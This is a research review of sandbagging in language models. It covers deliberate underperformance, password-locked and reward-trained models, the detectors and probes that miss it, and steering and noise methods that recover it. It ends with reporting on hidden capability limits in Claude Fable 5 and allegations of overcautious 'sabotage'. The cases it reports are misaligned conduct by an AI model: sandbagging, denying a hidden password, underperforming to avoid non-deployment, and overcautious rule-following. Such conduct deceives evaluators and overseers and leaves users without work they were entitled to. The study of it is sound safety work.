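Withholding an answer can take more work than giving it. To score far below chance on a multiple-choice test, a model has to know the right answers in order to avoid them. Clinicians use this principle to catch patients who fake poor results (*Below-Chance Blindness*, 2026). In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) had three models answer 210 questions while playing a truth-teller or a liar. Truth-telling took 10% fewer reasoning tokens than lying in Gemma, 51% fewer in GPT-OSS-120B and 68% fewer in Qwen. In one lie, GPT-OSS worked out that the answer was D and then chose among the other three, so a detector that looked for low effort would not flag that run.

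Unusually high effort wouldn't be a reliable sign of sandbagging either. When Morales and colleagues told models to answer without caring about the truth, the models used about as many tokens as when lying, or more, so the extra reasoning may come from working out how to play an odd role. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models became more honest the longer they reasoned about moral dilemmas. Sandbagging can also take little effort. When told to underperform, the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding the right answers.

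A low reading may also come from a weak model, an unwilling one, or an honest one told to be brief. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) found that GPT-5.6 agents wrote about 43% fewer output tokens at the low reasoning setting than at the highest, and judged the low setting enough for the work. Even when low effort lowers a score, the agent may not be holding back any skill. On a set of coding tasks, GPT-5.6-sol opened the saved change containing the reference fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at very high effort, according to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026). Some of the higher score at high effort may therefore come from finding the reference fix.

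Error patterns can sometimes distinguish sandbagging from a lack of ability. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to perform worse by an adjustable amount and compared its errors with those of a smaller Qwen model. When the two had the same score on multiple-choice questions, the reduced model missed more of the easy ones. At its lowest scores, it gave the same answer letter in up to 97% of its new errors. On tool calls, however, its errors closely resembled the smaller model's, so this comparison may be less useful for auditing agents. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found a similar limit. Checking for unusual patterns of right and wrong answers exposed models that sandbagged selectively but largely missed those that sandbagged on everything.

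The most serious objection is that sandbagging may not involve a representation of effort. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) used prompting and three kinds of training to make three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters sandbag. In their account, early layers check the prompt for a cue, such as a missing password, and write the result onto one direction in the residual stream. A later layer reads that direction and selects an answer.

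This works like a switch and doesn't require the model to represent how hard it is trying. A direction built by contrasting honest and sandbagged runs would find the switch, and *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that such a direction carries over from one dataset to another. A direction built from stories about persistence could miss it completely. One of Tan and colleagues' training methods also changes the whole state across many layers, so no single direction carries the switch. However, their tests used single multiple-choice questions, which leave little effort to withhold, and an agent that has to fail convincingly over forty turns may need more than a switch.

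### A blind test of sandbagging detectors

The auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues shows how hard it is to detect sandbagging when someone is trying to hide it. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them.

Two of the five models sandbagged. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on a set of security challenges that required tools. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that the red team had trained to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The three honest models had features meant to look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B padded with layers that did nothing, so that it looked bigger. The blue team could compare all five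 with an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B that it knew to be honest.

In the first phase, which allowed 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, vary the prompts and probe activations. In the second, with another 80 hours, it could also train the models. These are the probabilities of sandbagging that it gave each model:

| Model | Sandbagging? | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
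| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Its stated confidence is probably exaggerated, since the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.

The mistake about Yew matters most for an effort detector. One reason the blue team suspected Yew was that it repeated commands and strategies that had already failed. Llama 3.1 8B does this because it is a weak model, but the team expected better from Yew, which seemed to be a larger model. Interpreting an effort reading would require a similar judgement about what is normal for the model, and could go wrong in the same way.

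Changing the prompts also misled the team. Encouraging prompts raised Cedar's scores less than Yew's or the reference model's. Asking the models directly doesn't seem to work either. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cedar and Oak denied having a password that changed their behaviour, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B falsely confessed on 6 of 11 questions about sandbagging.

### What the probes and features picked up

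The blue team's probes were more informative than the transcripts. To train the probes, the team told each model to play an honest or dishonest character, followed this with a true or false statement, and fitted a linear probe to distinguish the two roles.

Cedar's deception readings were higher than the reference model's on many tests, and later analysis showed that they fell when Cedar received its password. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for whether each answer was right. This is the best evidence for the general hypothesis, because Cedar was imitating the reference model and its activations still looked different. But the probes measured deception, not effort. They also failed in tic-tac-toe, where the readings were higher when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered, and this failure is unexplained.

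The probes didn't work on Oak, whose readings were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. The blue team avoided being misled because it first prompted Oak to sandbag, saw that the probe's reading didn't rise as the scores fell, and discarded the result. This check would be just as useful for an effort direction.

Some false alarms came from double negatives, which set off the probes in Baobab and Oak. The team noticed this but had no clean way to correct for it. Maple's readings looked high only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared with a larger, more varied set. After the game, the team trained probes on examples of sandbagging instead of deception. These did about as well. They detected Cedar's sandbagging on two of the tests but not on a set of reasoning problems, and they missed Oak again.

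The researchers also examined SAE features after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. In both sandbaggers, some of the most active features were labelled as relating to programming errors, hedging and refusal. A feature labelled as acknowledging possibly incorrect information was more active in Cedar during tests than in ordinary chat, but its strength correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B's most active feature on the tests was about refusing an unethical request, although it hadn't refused anything, so it would have looked suspicious too.

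### Why the researchers prefer elicitation

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A detector has to flag sandbagging models without flagging honest ones. With elicitation, it doesn't matter if an honest model improves too, since the aim is only to measure what each model can do.

Training on one correct example from the test in question exposed Cedar in the second phase. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security challenges, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. That is much more than the 13 points Oak gained from its password, so the gain would have overstated the sandbagging. Baobab, though honest, gained 10 points on hard science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it.

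This approach needs a correct example, which may not exist for open-ended research. Training Oak on other tests did not improve its performance on the one it was sandbagging. A model that was hiding its sandbagging might also perform well during training and continue sandbagging elsewhere. Detectors are therefore still useful, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, for checking whether elicitation has worked and whether models are sandbagging at all.

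Cedar and Oak may have learned to imitate a weaker model automatically, without representing themselves as holding back. A probe for withheld effort might more easily catch a model that fails deliberately, but such a model might also be better at evading the probe.

### Intending to fail and failing

Other detectors measure something correlated with sandbagging rather than sandbagging itself. A model that sandbags only on tests must be able to recognise a test, and *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes could separate test prompts from real use. The forum post *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* examined whether such a direction drives sandbagging in Llama 3.1 8B and reported that it detects the test, not the sabotage. An honest model that recognises a test would therefore also trigger such a detector.

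Even a model's stated plan to sandbag doesn't prove that it sandbagged. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform on coding tasks and then produced correct code.

Agents add another complication because their actions depend on the options available at each step. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, tested whether an activation score for reward hacking could predict an agent's next bad action in a household game with added opportunities to cheat. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score improved predictions by only 0.02 over the base rate. Adding details of the situation and the model's uncertainty about its next token raised the gain to 0.16. The agent that cheated most often did not have the highest average activation score. An effort reading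 would probably need similar context, since low effort on the first step of a task means something different from low effort after ten failures.

### A test with three kinds of failure

Researchers could test whether an effort direction detects sandbagging by comparing a weak model, an unwilling model and an honest model told to be brief, all failing the same task.

The weak model is the hardest to arrange. Taylor and colleagues point out that researchers can't reliably verify that a model has lost an ability, so it would be better to use a model that never had it. Researchers could invent a small programming language, teach it to one copy of an open model, and use an untaught copy as the weak model. Because the two copies would otherwise be nearly identical, a direction should mean about the same thing in both, which would be doubtful for two models of different sizes.

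The unwilling model is the taught copy, given a reason to fail. *Propensities Please* (2026) offers a way to do this by presenting harmless data-analysis questions as a test of a dangerous ability. A second unwilling version should be trained to fail, because that may work through a different mechanism. The brief model is the taught copy, told to do its best in very few tokens.

The researchers would keep only tasks that the taught copy normally solves and that all three fail. They would take the readings at the same point in each run, such as just after the first failed test, and compare them with the taught copy's normal readings. These are some of the possible results:

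| Weak | Unwilling | Brief | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Low | Normal | The direction picks out withholding |
| Normal | Low | Low | It picks out low effort, whatever the reason |
| Low | Low | Low | It picks out failure, or something common to poor work |
| Normal | High | Normal | Withholding takes extra work |
| Normal | Normal | Normal | It doesn't detect this kind of sandbagging |

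The second row seems most likely for an unwilling model that just does less, since these directions come from contrasts between more and less work. That outcome would still be useful, because an auditor usually knows whether anyone told the agent to be brief. The last row seems more likely for a model with a trained-in switch.

The direction would also have to outperform methods that take less compute or are better tested. If a token count separated the three models equally well, there would be no reason to read the activations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) already reports a strong anomaly in the activations of a sandbagging Gemma-2 model on ordinary multiple-choice questions, without using an effort direction.

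### How many alarms would be real?

Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms if sandbagging were rare. Suppose agents sandbag in 1% of 10,000 runs, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of honest runs. It would flag 90 of the 100 sandbagged runs and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so the share of flagged runs that are real is:

90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

In the auditing game, where two of the five models (40%) were sandbaggers, about 92% of the same detector's alarms would have been real. The true rate in ordinary testing may be well below 1%. Bloom and Taylor's *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging* found no overt signs of sandbagging in recent testing runs. At a rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of the alarms would be real.

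If 1% of runs were sandbagged, the detector could flag no more than about 0.9% of honest runs for half its alarms to be real. No internal reading tested so far has been shown to have such a low false-alarm rate on agents. Task badness would raise far too many false alarms as a warning of cheating, since most honest runs reached the level at which others cheated.

A 15% hit rate could still be useful if a flag only leads to a closer look. Auditors would examine 585 runs instead of 10,000 and miss 10 of the 100 sandbagged ones. If they added a second detector with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, about 77% of the runs flagged by both would be sandbagged. But detectors' mistakes often have a common cause. For example, Baobab's double negatives could make two different probes wrongly flag the same answer, and would do so in every run.

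## Can steering recover performance that a model withholds?

On multiple-choice tests, steering can recover nearly all the performance withheld by some models that were deliberately built to sandbag. The best results come from setting the component of the model's activations along a direction to a chosen value. Earlier attempts that added a fixed amount along a direction had failed. These methods change which answer a model gives, but no published study seems to have used steering to make a sandbagging agent work harder through a long task.

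In the first test of this question, *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared elicitation methods on models whose abilities they had deliberately hidden. On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning (further training of the weights) recovered the hidden ability, but steering didn't. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked.

### Models with a password

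Many of these experiments use password-locked models. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced these models, which are capable models trained to give strong answers when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. In the coding experiment, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters wrote good code with the password, but without it wrote code like that of Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters. Since the password reveals the model's full ability, researchers can measure how much of that ability a method recovers without the password. Cedar and Oak, the sandbaggers in the auditing game, had locks of this kind.

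Fine-tuning easily removes these password locks. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, though MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred. Training on one ability could also unlock others, even those locked with a different password. But fine-tuning is less reliable without good demonstrations, and there may be nobody who can write them when the hidden abilities exceed any human's.

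### Adding an amount or setting a value

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) revisited the verdict on steering in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They recorded a locked model's activations on about 40 questions, with and without the password. At each layer they built a direction v, with a length of 1, from the difference between the two averages. Instead of adding a multiple of v to the stream h, grafting uses this:

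h′ = h − (h·v)v + t·v

The subtraction removes the residual stream's component along v, and the last term sets that component to t, its average value when the model answers honestly. Everything orthogonal to v stays the same.

In a locked version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reading was about −28 without the password and +68 with it. The researchers set it to a series of values between the two and measured accuracy at each. Accuracy stayed low at first, was halfway through its rise at a reading of roughly +31, about 61% of the way up the range, and then levelled off. They describe this as a gate with a threshold, although most of the rise was spread over about a third of the range.

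Suppose three questions have different readings while the model is locked, and the gate opens at exactly +31:

| Question | Locked reading | After adding 60 | After setting to 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −40 | 20 (still locked) | 68 (open) |
| Second | −28 | 32 (open) | 68 (open) |
| Third | −16 | 44 (open) | 68 (open) |

Adding 60 opens the gate for only two of the questions. Adding 30 would open it for none, so someone who tested only that amount would conclude that the direction has no effect. Setting the reading to zero, a common way to remove a direction, would also fail because zero is below the threshold.

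Adding 96, the full difference between the two averages, would open the gate for all three. The threshold therefore explains why weak steering fails, but not why strong steering would. The main comparison by Le and colleagues includes setting the reading to zero but not adding the full difference, so part of their method's advantage over earlier steering may come from better choices of strength and layers. Setting the reading does have one clear benefit when steering at several layers, because each graft returns the reading to a fixed value, while repeated additions can build up.

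### How much performance came back

The researchers grafted at up to five layers. They picked these one at a time, choosing whichever layer brought the locked model's answer probabilities closest to its honest ones. They measured the result as a share of the hidden performance:

recovery = (steered accuracy − locked accuracy) ÷ (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

A model that scores 10% when locked, 90% when honest and 86% when steered has a recovery of 95%. Across eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94% to 101% on grade-school science questions that the researchers hadn't used to build it. These are five of the eleven:

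| Model | Hidden accuracy (points) | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Setting to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80 | 98% | 102% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98 | 94% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82 | 96% | 92% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 82 | 98% | 90% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 96 | 100% | 100% | 101% |

A random direction recovered at most 1%. A fixed graft also can't contain the answers to new questions, so the knowledge must come from the model.

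The locked 32B model got almost every question wrong, so it must have used its knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. Unlocking it mostly changes which letter it gives as its answer. This lock doesn't work by making the model think less.

The choice of layers mattered more than the number of recordings. Five random layers recovered 74% to 82% in three password-locked models, while grafting every middle and late layer of Llama-3-8B recovered only 45%, apparently because so many edits distorted the model's processing. A direction built from five honest and five sandbagged recordings worked about as well as the original.

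Le and colleagues also tested grafting on models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Grafting recovered 99% and 94% in two versions of Mistral-7B, and 44% in Gemma-2-9B. For multiple-choice questions, at least, the earlier failure seems to have been due to the particular steering methods used.

The evidence on code is weaker. In three models specialised for coding, grafting recovered 92% to 105% of the withheld performance on short Python problems. In Qwen3-4B, a general model, it recovered 39% and lowered the score by 22 points when the password was given. The researchers built these locks themselves, and in two of the specialised models, setting the reading to zero also recovered over 90% on average. A harder lock on code might resist both methods.

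Grafting also worked on models that learned to sandbag through rewards. The researchers rewarded models for wrong answers when the prompt announced an evaluation and for right answers otherwise, and grafting recovered 95% to 101% in three such models. They also rewarded a model for sandbagging in freely written text. In three of the four usable training runs, no graft worked on this model without damaging the writing. The withholding was spread over many tokens, so a graft could not undo it at a single answer token. An agent that withholds effort over forty turns would probably be more like this model than like the models that answer with a letter.

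### One direction for many subjects

A steering direction built on one dataset and applied to another recovered an average of 91% to 98% of the withheld performance in Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, about as much as on the original dataset. For example, a direction built from school science questions could restore hidden knowledge about dangerous biology. An auditor could therefore build a direction on harmless questions and use it to measure a dangerous ability.

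In this test, however, a single round of training had locked performance on both datasets, so both locks could have relied on the same mechanism. In a stricter test, which moved a direction between separately trained models, recovery was 48% to 76%. Directions didn't transfer from one cause of sandbagging to another. A direction built from a prompt that asked for wrong answers recovered about 0% in models with a trained password lock.

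The same reading can detect sandbagging. With a direction built on school science, it caught all the sandbagging on hazardous-knowledge questions, with false alarms on 5% of honest answers. The model's confidence in its answers was a much worse indicator. But when the sandbagging had a different cause, the reading ranked a sandbagged answer above an honest one only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Good results on sandbagging with one cause are therefore weak evidence that the detector would catch real sandbagging.

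### Where in the model the gate sits

Tan and colleagues, from the same group, used their causal model of sandbagging to predict which layer to graft. Under this model, a single graft should work only between the last layer that adds to the sandbagging signal and the first that determines the answer. Later layers can restore the signal if the graft comes before this range, and the wrong answer has already passed into the rest of the stream if it comes after.

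The experiments covered 33 runs across three models, with performance hidden by prompted, password or reward-trained locks. Grafting at one layer recovered at least 70% of the hidden performance in 28 runs, and the median recovery across all 33 was 96%. The layer that added most to the signal was a good guide to the best layer for grafting (r = 0.84).

The prediction is only approximate. In one Llama-3-8B run, the largest addition to the signal came at layer 15 and the answer settled near layer 22, but grafts worked from layer 11 to layer 19. In a failed Qwen run, the signal was still growing after the answer had begun to settle. One graft recovered 44%, and grafting all the middle and late layers recovered 95%. Grafting all those layers in a failed Mistral run recovered only 16%.

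Single grafts almost completely failed on circuit-broken models, with a median recovery between 1% and 5% depending on the model. These models have a password lock and a second round of training that pushes activations in the middle layers away from their normal values whenever the password is missing, so the next layer undoes a correction made at a single layer.

Le and colleagues had the same problem with a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues released. Grafting recovered 89% when they scored only the answer letter. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and coherent recovery was only 35%. An elicitation test scored on one letter can therefore appear to succeed even when the model's output would be useless in an agent.

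Tan and colleagues did unlock circuit-broken models with a different method, context grafting. They stored the data that the password leaves in the model's attention layers and supplied it while the model answered a prompt without the password. Recovery was 100% in all three models. They also proved that this gives the same answers as putting the password in the prompt, so the method is less useful to an auditor than one might expect from the recovery rate. Wrong passwords in the same format worked too, so an auditor could have unlocked these particular models by typing one.

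### Starting without an honest example

Grafting needs honest examples, which an auditor may not have. When Le and colleagues estimated the direction without the password, recovery on hazardous questions fell to about 28%. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) replaced the honest examples with questions whose correct answers are known.

For each of these questions, they calculated how small changes to the residual stream would alter the scores of the four answer letters. They then built a single vector in 40 small steps, moving the correct letter towards the top score on all the questions at once. Finally, they repeated the grafting with the average stream plus this vector in place of the honest recordings.

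A steering vector trained on 40 labelled questions raised average accuracy on new questions from 5% to 85% across six locked models. Fine-tuning on the same questions reached 88%, and the honest models scored 92%. A vector fitted exactly to the labelled questions scored 92% on those questions but only 61% on new ones. A vector trained on only one labelled question could favour that question's answer letter. In one Qwen model, it produced the same letter on 65 of 100 new questions.

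The new directions were nearly at right angles to the ones from honest recordings, with a median absolute cosine similarity of 0.05. One locked Mistral model reached 72% accuracy with the new direction and 2% with the honest one. Very different directions can therefore recover the same ability, and recovering it with one of them doesn't show which direction the model normally uses to withhold it.

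### Editing attention heads

Niyigaba and colleagues found that attention heads vary together less under a sandbagging prompt, and they used this to choose where to intervene. At the last token of the prompt, they zeroed the outputs of the heads that had lost the most links within their group. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping method, this recovered more performance than zeroing 20 random sets of heads did on average, though not necessarily more than the best of those sets. It lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

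Switching heads off gave only part of the performance back. For a larger effect, the researchers trained a small adjustment to each selected head's output, using correct answers. These are the MMLU scores for models that had prompts to underperform:

| Model | No intervention | Noise in the weights | Fine-tuning a small add-on | Trained head edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 33.0% | 64.9% | 71.4% |
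| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 56.5% | 57.1% | 70.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 45.9% | 60.1% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 40.7% | 74.5% | 76.8% |

The head edits also gave results that varied less between runs than those from fine-tuning. But they need correct answers to train on, so they are closer to a very small fine-tune than to steering with a ready-made direction.

On two password-locked Mistral models, the edits reached about 52%, while full fine-tuning reached 28% and 18%. Putting five solved examples in the prompt reached 58% and 51% without changing the model, so these locks are a weak test of any method that works on a model's internals. Niyigaba and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the changes in the head network cause sandbagging.

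### Steering the recognition of a test

A model that sandbags only when it recognises a test might stop if steering suppressed that recognition. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It scored 58.6% when answering honestly and 15.6% when prompted to sandbag, so it withheld 43 points of accuracy.

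Steering with their evaluation-awareness probes recovered less than 5% of this gap. The best SAE feature recovered 25%, while adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model it was in real use recovered 83%. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't use its representation of being tested to sandbag on these questions, which seems likely because the prompt had told it to underperform. *A Fine-Tuning-Installed Routing Subspace* (2026) shows that the approach can work when training has tied a behaviour to recognising a test. Holding a small set of directions fixed narrowed the difference between test and ordinary behaviour in 11 of 12 cases, though the behaviours weren't hidden abilities.

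Even the SAE result may not be real recovery. A model that scores 15.6% by avoiding correct answers would rise to 25% if steering just made it guess. As a share of the hidden accuracy, that is:

(25 − 15.6) ÷ (58.6 − 15.6) ≈ 22%

A feature for Japanese emoticons, included as an unrelated control, recovered 21.8%. The best relevant feature brought accuracy to only about 26%. Steering may therefore have disrupted the model's avoidance of right answers without restoring much knowledge.

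One of the features was labeled "Expressing or achieving the best/optimal performance", which is close to what an effort direction might represent. Steering with it had no significant effect. The test covered only one feature at a few steering strengths, but it does not support the idea that a general push to do well would undo sandbagging.

### When random noise helps

Random changes can also raise a sandbagging model's score. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) added increasing amounts of random noise to a model's weights. Noise should only worsen a model that isn't sandbagging, but in one that is, it may break whatever suppresses the right answers before it does much damage to the knowledge behind them.

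Each model was tested at 100 noise levels with five sets of random numbers, and its best score was divided by its score without noise. This ratio was at most 1.14 for honest models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging ones. Taking the best of so many attempts inflates the ratio, and guessing could explain some of the gains on multiple-choice tests.

Neither problem explains their most interesting case well. Mistral Large searched through files before answering a maths question, and one file contained a note saying that it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well. Nobody had told it to underperform, but it solved only 20 of 30 problems and sometimes wrote that it would give a wrong answer to stay under the limit. Two noised versions solved all 30. If noise had no effect and each answer had a two-thirds chance of being right, the chance of even one perfect score in 500 attempts would be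 about 0.3%:

500 × (2/3)³⁰ ≈ 0.003

The noised versions with perfect scores also didn't mention the note in their reasoning. They seem to have stopped responding to the incentive, with no sign that they were trying harder at the maths.

Later results with noise are mixed. Le and colleagues used it to recover at most 3% in their eleven password-locked models. Niyigaba and colleagues found that noise raised one model's average score by 29 points and slightly lowered another's. The results may differ partly because Tice and colleagues reported the best noised version, while Niyigaba and colleagues averaged over repeated trials. The kind of lock probably matters too.

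### What this says about effort

These methods mostly get a model to give answers it already knows. The locked and unlocked models can do the same amount of work on a multiple-choice question, so a higher score after steering doesn't show that the model worked longer or checked more. Mistral Large came closest to an agent because it used tools, but its hidden performance was still on single maths questions.

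Steering has helped ordinary agents on long tasks, including the household agents that Zhao and colleagues studied. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) reports that switching between steering policies while a coding agent works gives better results than using one policy throughout. Neither study hid an ability from the agent or asked it to underperform, so steering can't have recovered withheld performance in either.

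Researchers could test this directly by training a coding agent to make up to ten honest attempts when a password is present, and otherwise to stop after two and report that it can't find a fix. They would graft the honest reading just after each failed test and count the further attempts. If the graft restored attempts only on tasks where the agent had stopped on purpose, it would have undone the withholding. If it lengthened every run, including those on impossible tasks, it would have changed persistence in general. Grafting failed to unlock freely written answers, so restoring persistence will probably be harder than changing a one-letter answer.

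## Could steering be used to hide underperformance?

Steering could be used to hide underperformance. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that made the model less useful for some AI research without telling the user, and it named steering vectors as one possible method. It withdrew the hidden safeguards within days. Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether it used steering or how much worse the answers became, so the case is weak evidence about how well hidden steering works.

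### Who could hide it from whom

A developer could hide underperformance by serving users a weaker version of a model than they think they are using. Fable 5 is the documented example.

Someone who runs a model could also use steering to make a dangerous skill look weaker to an evaluator than it is. No published case seems to exist, but it is technically plausible. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so an evaluator who checked only the weights would find nothing wrong. It can also lower scores a great deal, as Sheng and colleagues' length direction did on hard science questions, although some of their scores fell below chance, which would look suspicious.

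Most of the evidence about models hiding their own effort from their developers comes from models that people prompted or trained to underperform. There are also occasional signs that other models consider hiding their effort, such as those Anthropic reports for a variant of Claude Mythos 5.

### Claude Fable 5's invisible safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners. Most of Fable 5's new safeguards were visible to users. For example, if a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user got a notice.

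Anthropic's system card for the two models described a different arrangement for work on the most advanced language models, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. Willison (2026) quotes the passage. Fable 5 would keep answering, but the safeguards would limit its effectiveness and would "not be visible to the user". They would use methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights instead of the whole model.

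Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of those organisations' own traffic affected could be much larger. It would be about 30% (0.03 ÷ 0.1) if they sent an average amount of traffic, and about 3% if they sent ten times the average.

Anthropic worried about speeding up AI development, and especially about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the ban through safeguards would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it.

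These are reasons to limit the model, but they don't explain why the limit had to be secret. Anthropic explained the secrecy only when it apologised, in a statement that Willison also quotes. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives.

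Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, but asked why it hadn't done the same for AI research. He thought the hidden limits were more about protecting the company's competitive position than about safety. He also called a model that becomes less intelligent without his knowledge "categorically misaligned".

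Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that others worried about public-interest research and benchmarking. Hiding a limit from users can distort benchmarks because it can also hide the limit from evaluators. An academic testing whether Fable 5 could build a pretraining pipeline might have measured the limited version and reported the result as the model's real ability. Anthropic stated whether its own tests used Mythos 5 or the safeguarded Fable 5, but an outside tester with an ordinary account could not choose between them.

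The secrecy also seems poorly suited to its purpose. A large competitor that had read the system card could run thousands of tasks to look for a drop in quality, while a student with one failed training run couldn't. Users can also report a safeguard's mistakes when they can see it acting. The day after the release, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and triggered a downgrade to the weaker model. The same question soon got a normal answer. If the safeguard had instead made the answer slightly worse, the writer probably wouldn't have noticed.

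Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June, one day after the release, and told *WIRED*, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize". It said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the limit on AI research, which Willison would have preferred it to drop. Lambert wrote that the change addressed a key concern but didn't fully restore trust.

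### What remains unknown about the hidden limits

Anthropic hasn't published which of the three methods it used. If it used steering vectors, it hasn't said what they represented, where in the model it added them or how strongly. It also hasn't published how much they lowered performance on any task, or the false-positive rate behind its claim of "very few". A vector could have suppressed knowledge of training systems, made the model think less, or pushed it towards simpler designs, and only some of these would be a change in effort.

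One clue is Anthropic's statement in the revised system card that the original safeguards changed the model's capabilities while it ran. Early prototypes of the safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures, which led to apparent distress in the model. Anthropic then tracked signs of distress, partly with probes, and reported that the model showed no more distress with the released safeguards than without any.

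A crude intervention may leave traces in the reasoning, just as some steered models visibly stop midway and correct themselves. But the released version seems to have avoided at least the most obvious traces. Apparent distress doesn't measure ability, so we can't tell from this result whether the answers got slightly or much worse.

### The sabotage allegations of November 2026

Anthropic took a different approach with its next limit on AI research. On 9 November, it released a new version of the model with the post *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the post's passage about AI research. During training, Anthropic had limited the model's progress in skills that could most directly speed up AI development. In areas such as improving language model architectures and optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips,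 Fable 5.2 performed at about the level of the weaker Opus 5.5.

The company said this didn't affect related abilities such as agentic coding and traditional machine learning research, and that it didn't alter those abilities while serving the model. Requests on a few topics would visibly fall back to Opus 5.

A developer can steer some requests and leave others alone, but the limit in Fable 5.2 is built into the weights, which are the same for every user. The limit was public from the start, so it isn't concealment, although users can't tell exactly which tasks it affects.

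On 24 November the developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models would try to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Schirano was so frustrated that he set up a tool to send such work to other companies' models. An Anthropic spokesperson, Edwin Arbus, replied the next day that the company didn't degrade answers about AI research when serving the model.

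KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) describes one of the allegations that followed. A developer known as Astropulse compared a model trained for 24,000 steps under Claude's supervision with one trained for only 4,000 steps under Google's Gemini Neon. He then had Gemini audit his other projects and reported that it had found "active decisions" to slow down his tools.

Arbus gave a fuller denial on 28 November. He said that Anthropic hadn't trained Claude to sabotage work, and that the hidden safeguards had applied to some language model research for the first two days after Fable 5's release. Many of the new complaints looked to him like "overcaution", in which Claude follows too strictly the rules it made up during a long task. He said this also happened with Opus 5.5, which didn't have the new training limits, and wasn't specific to machine learning.

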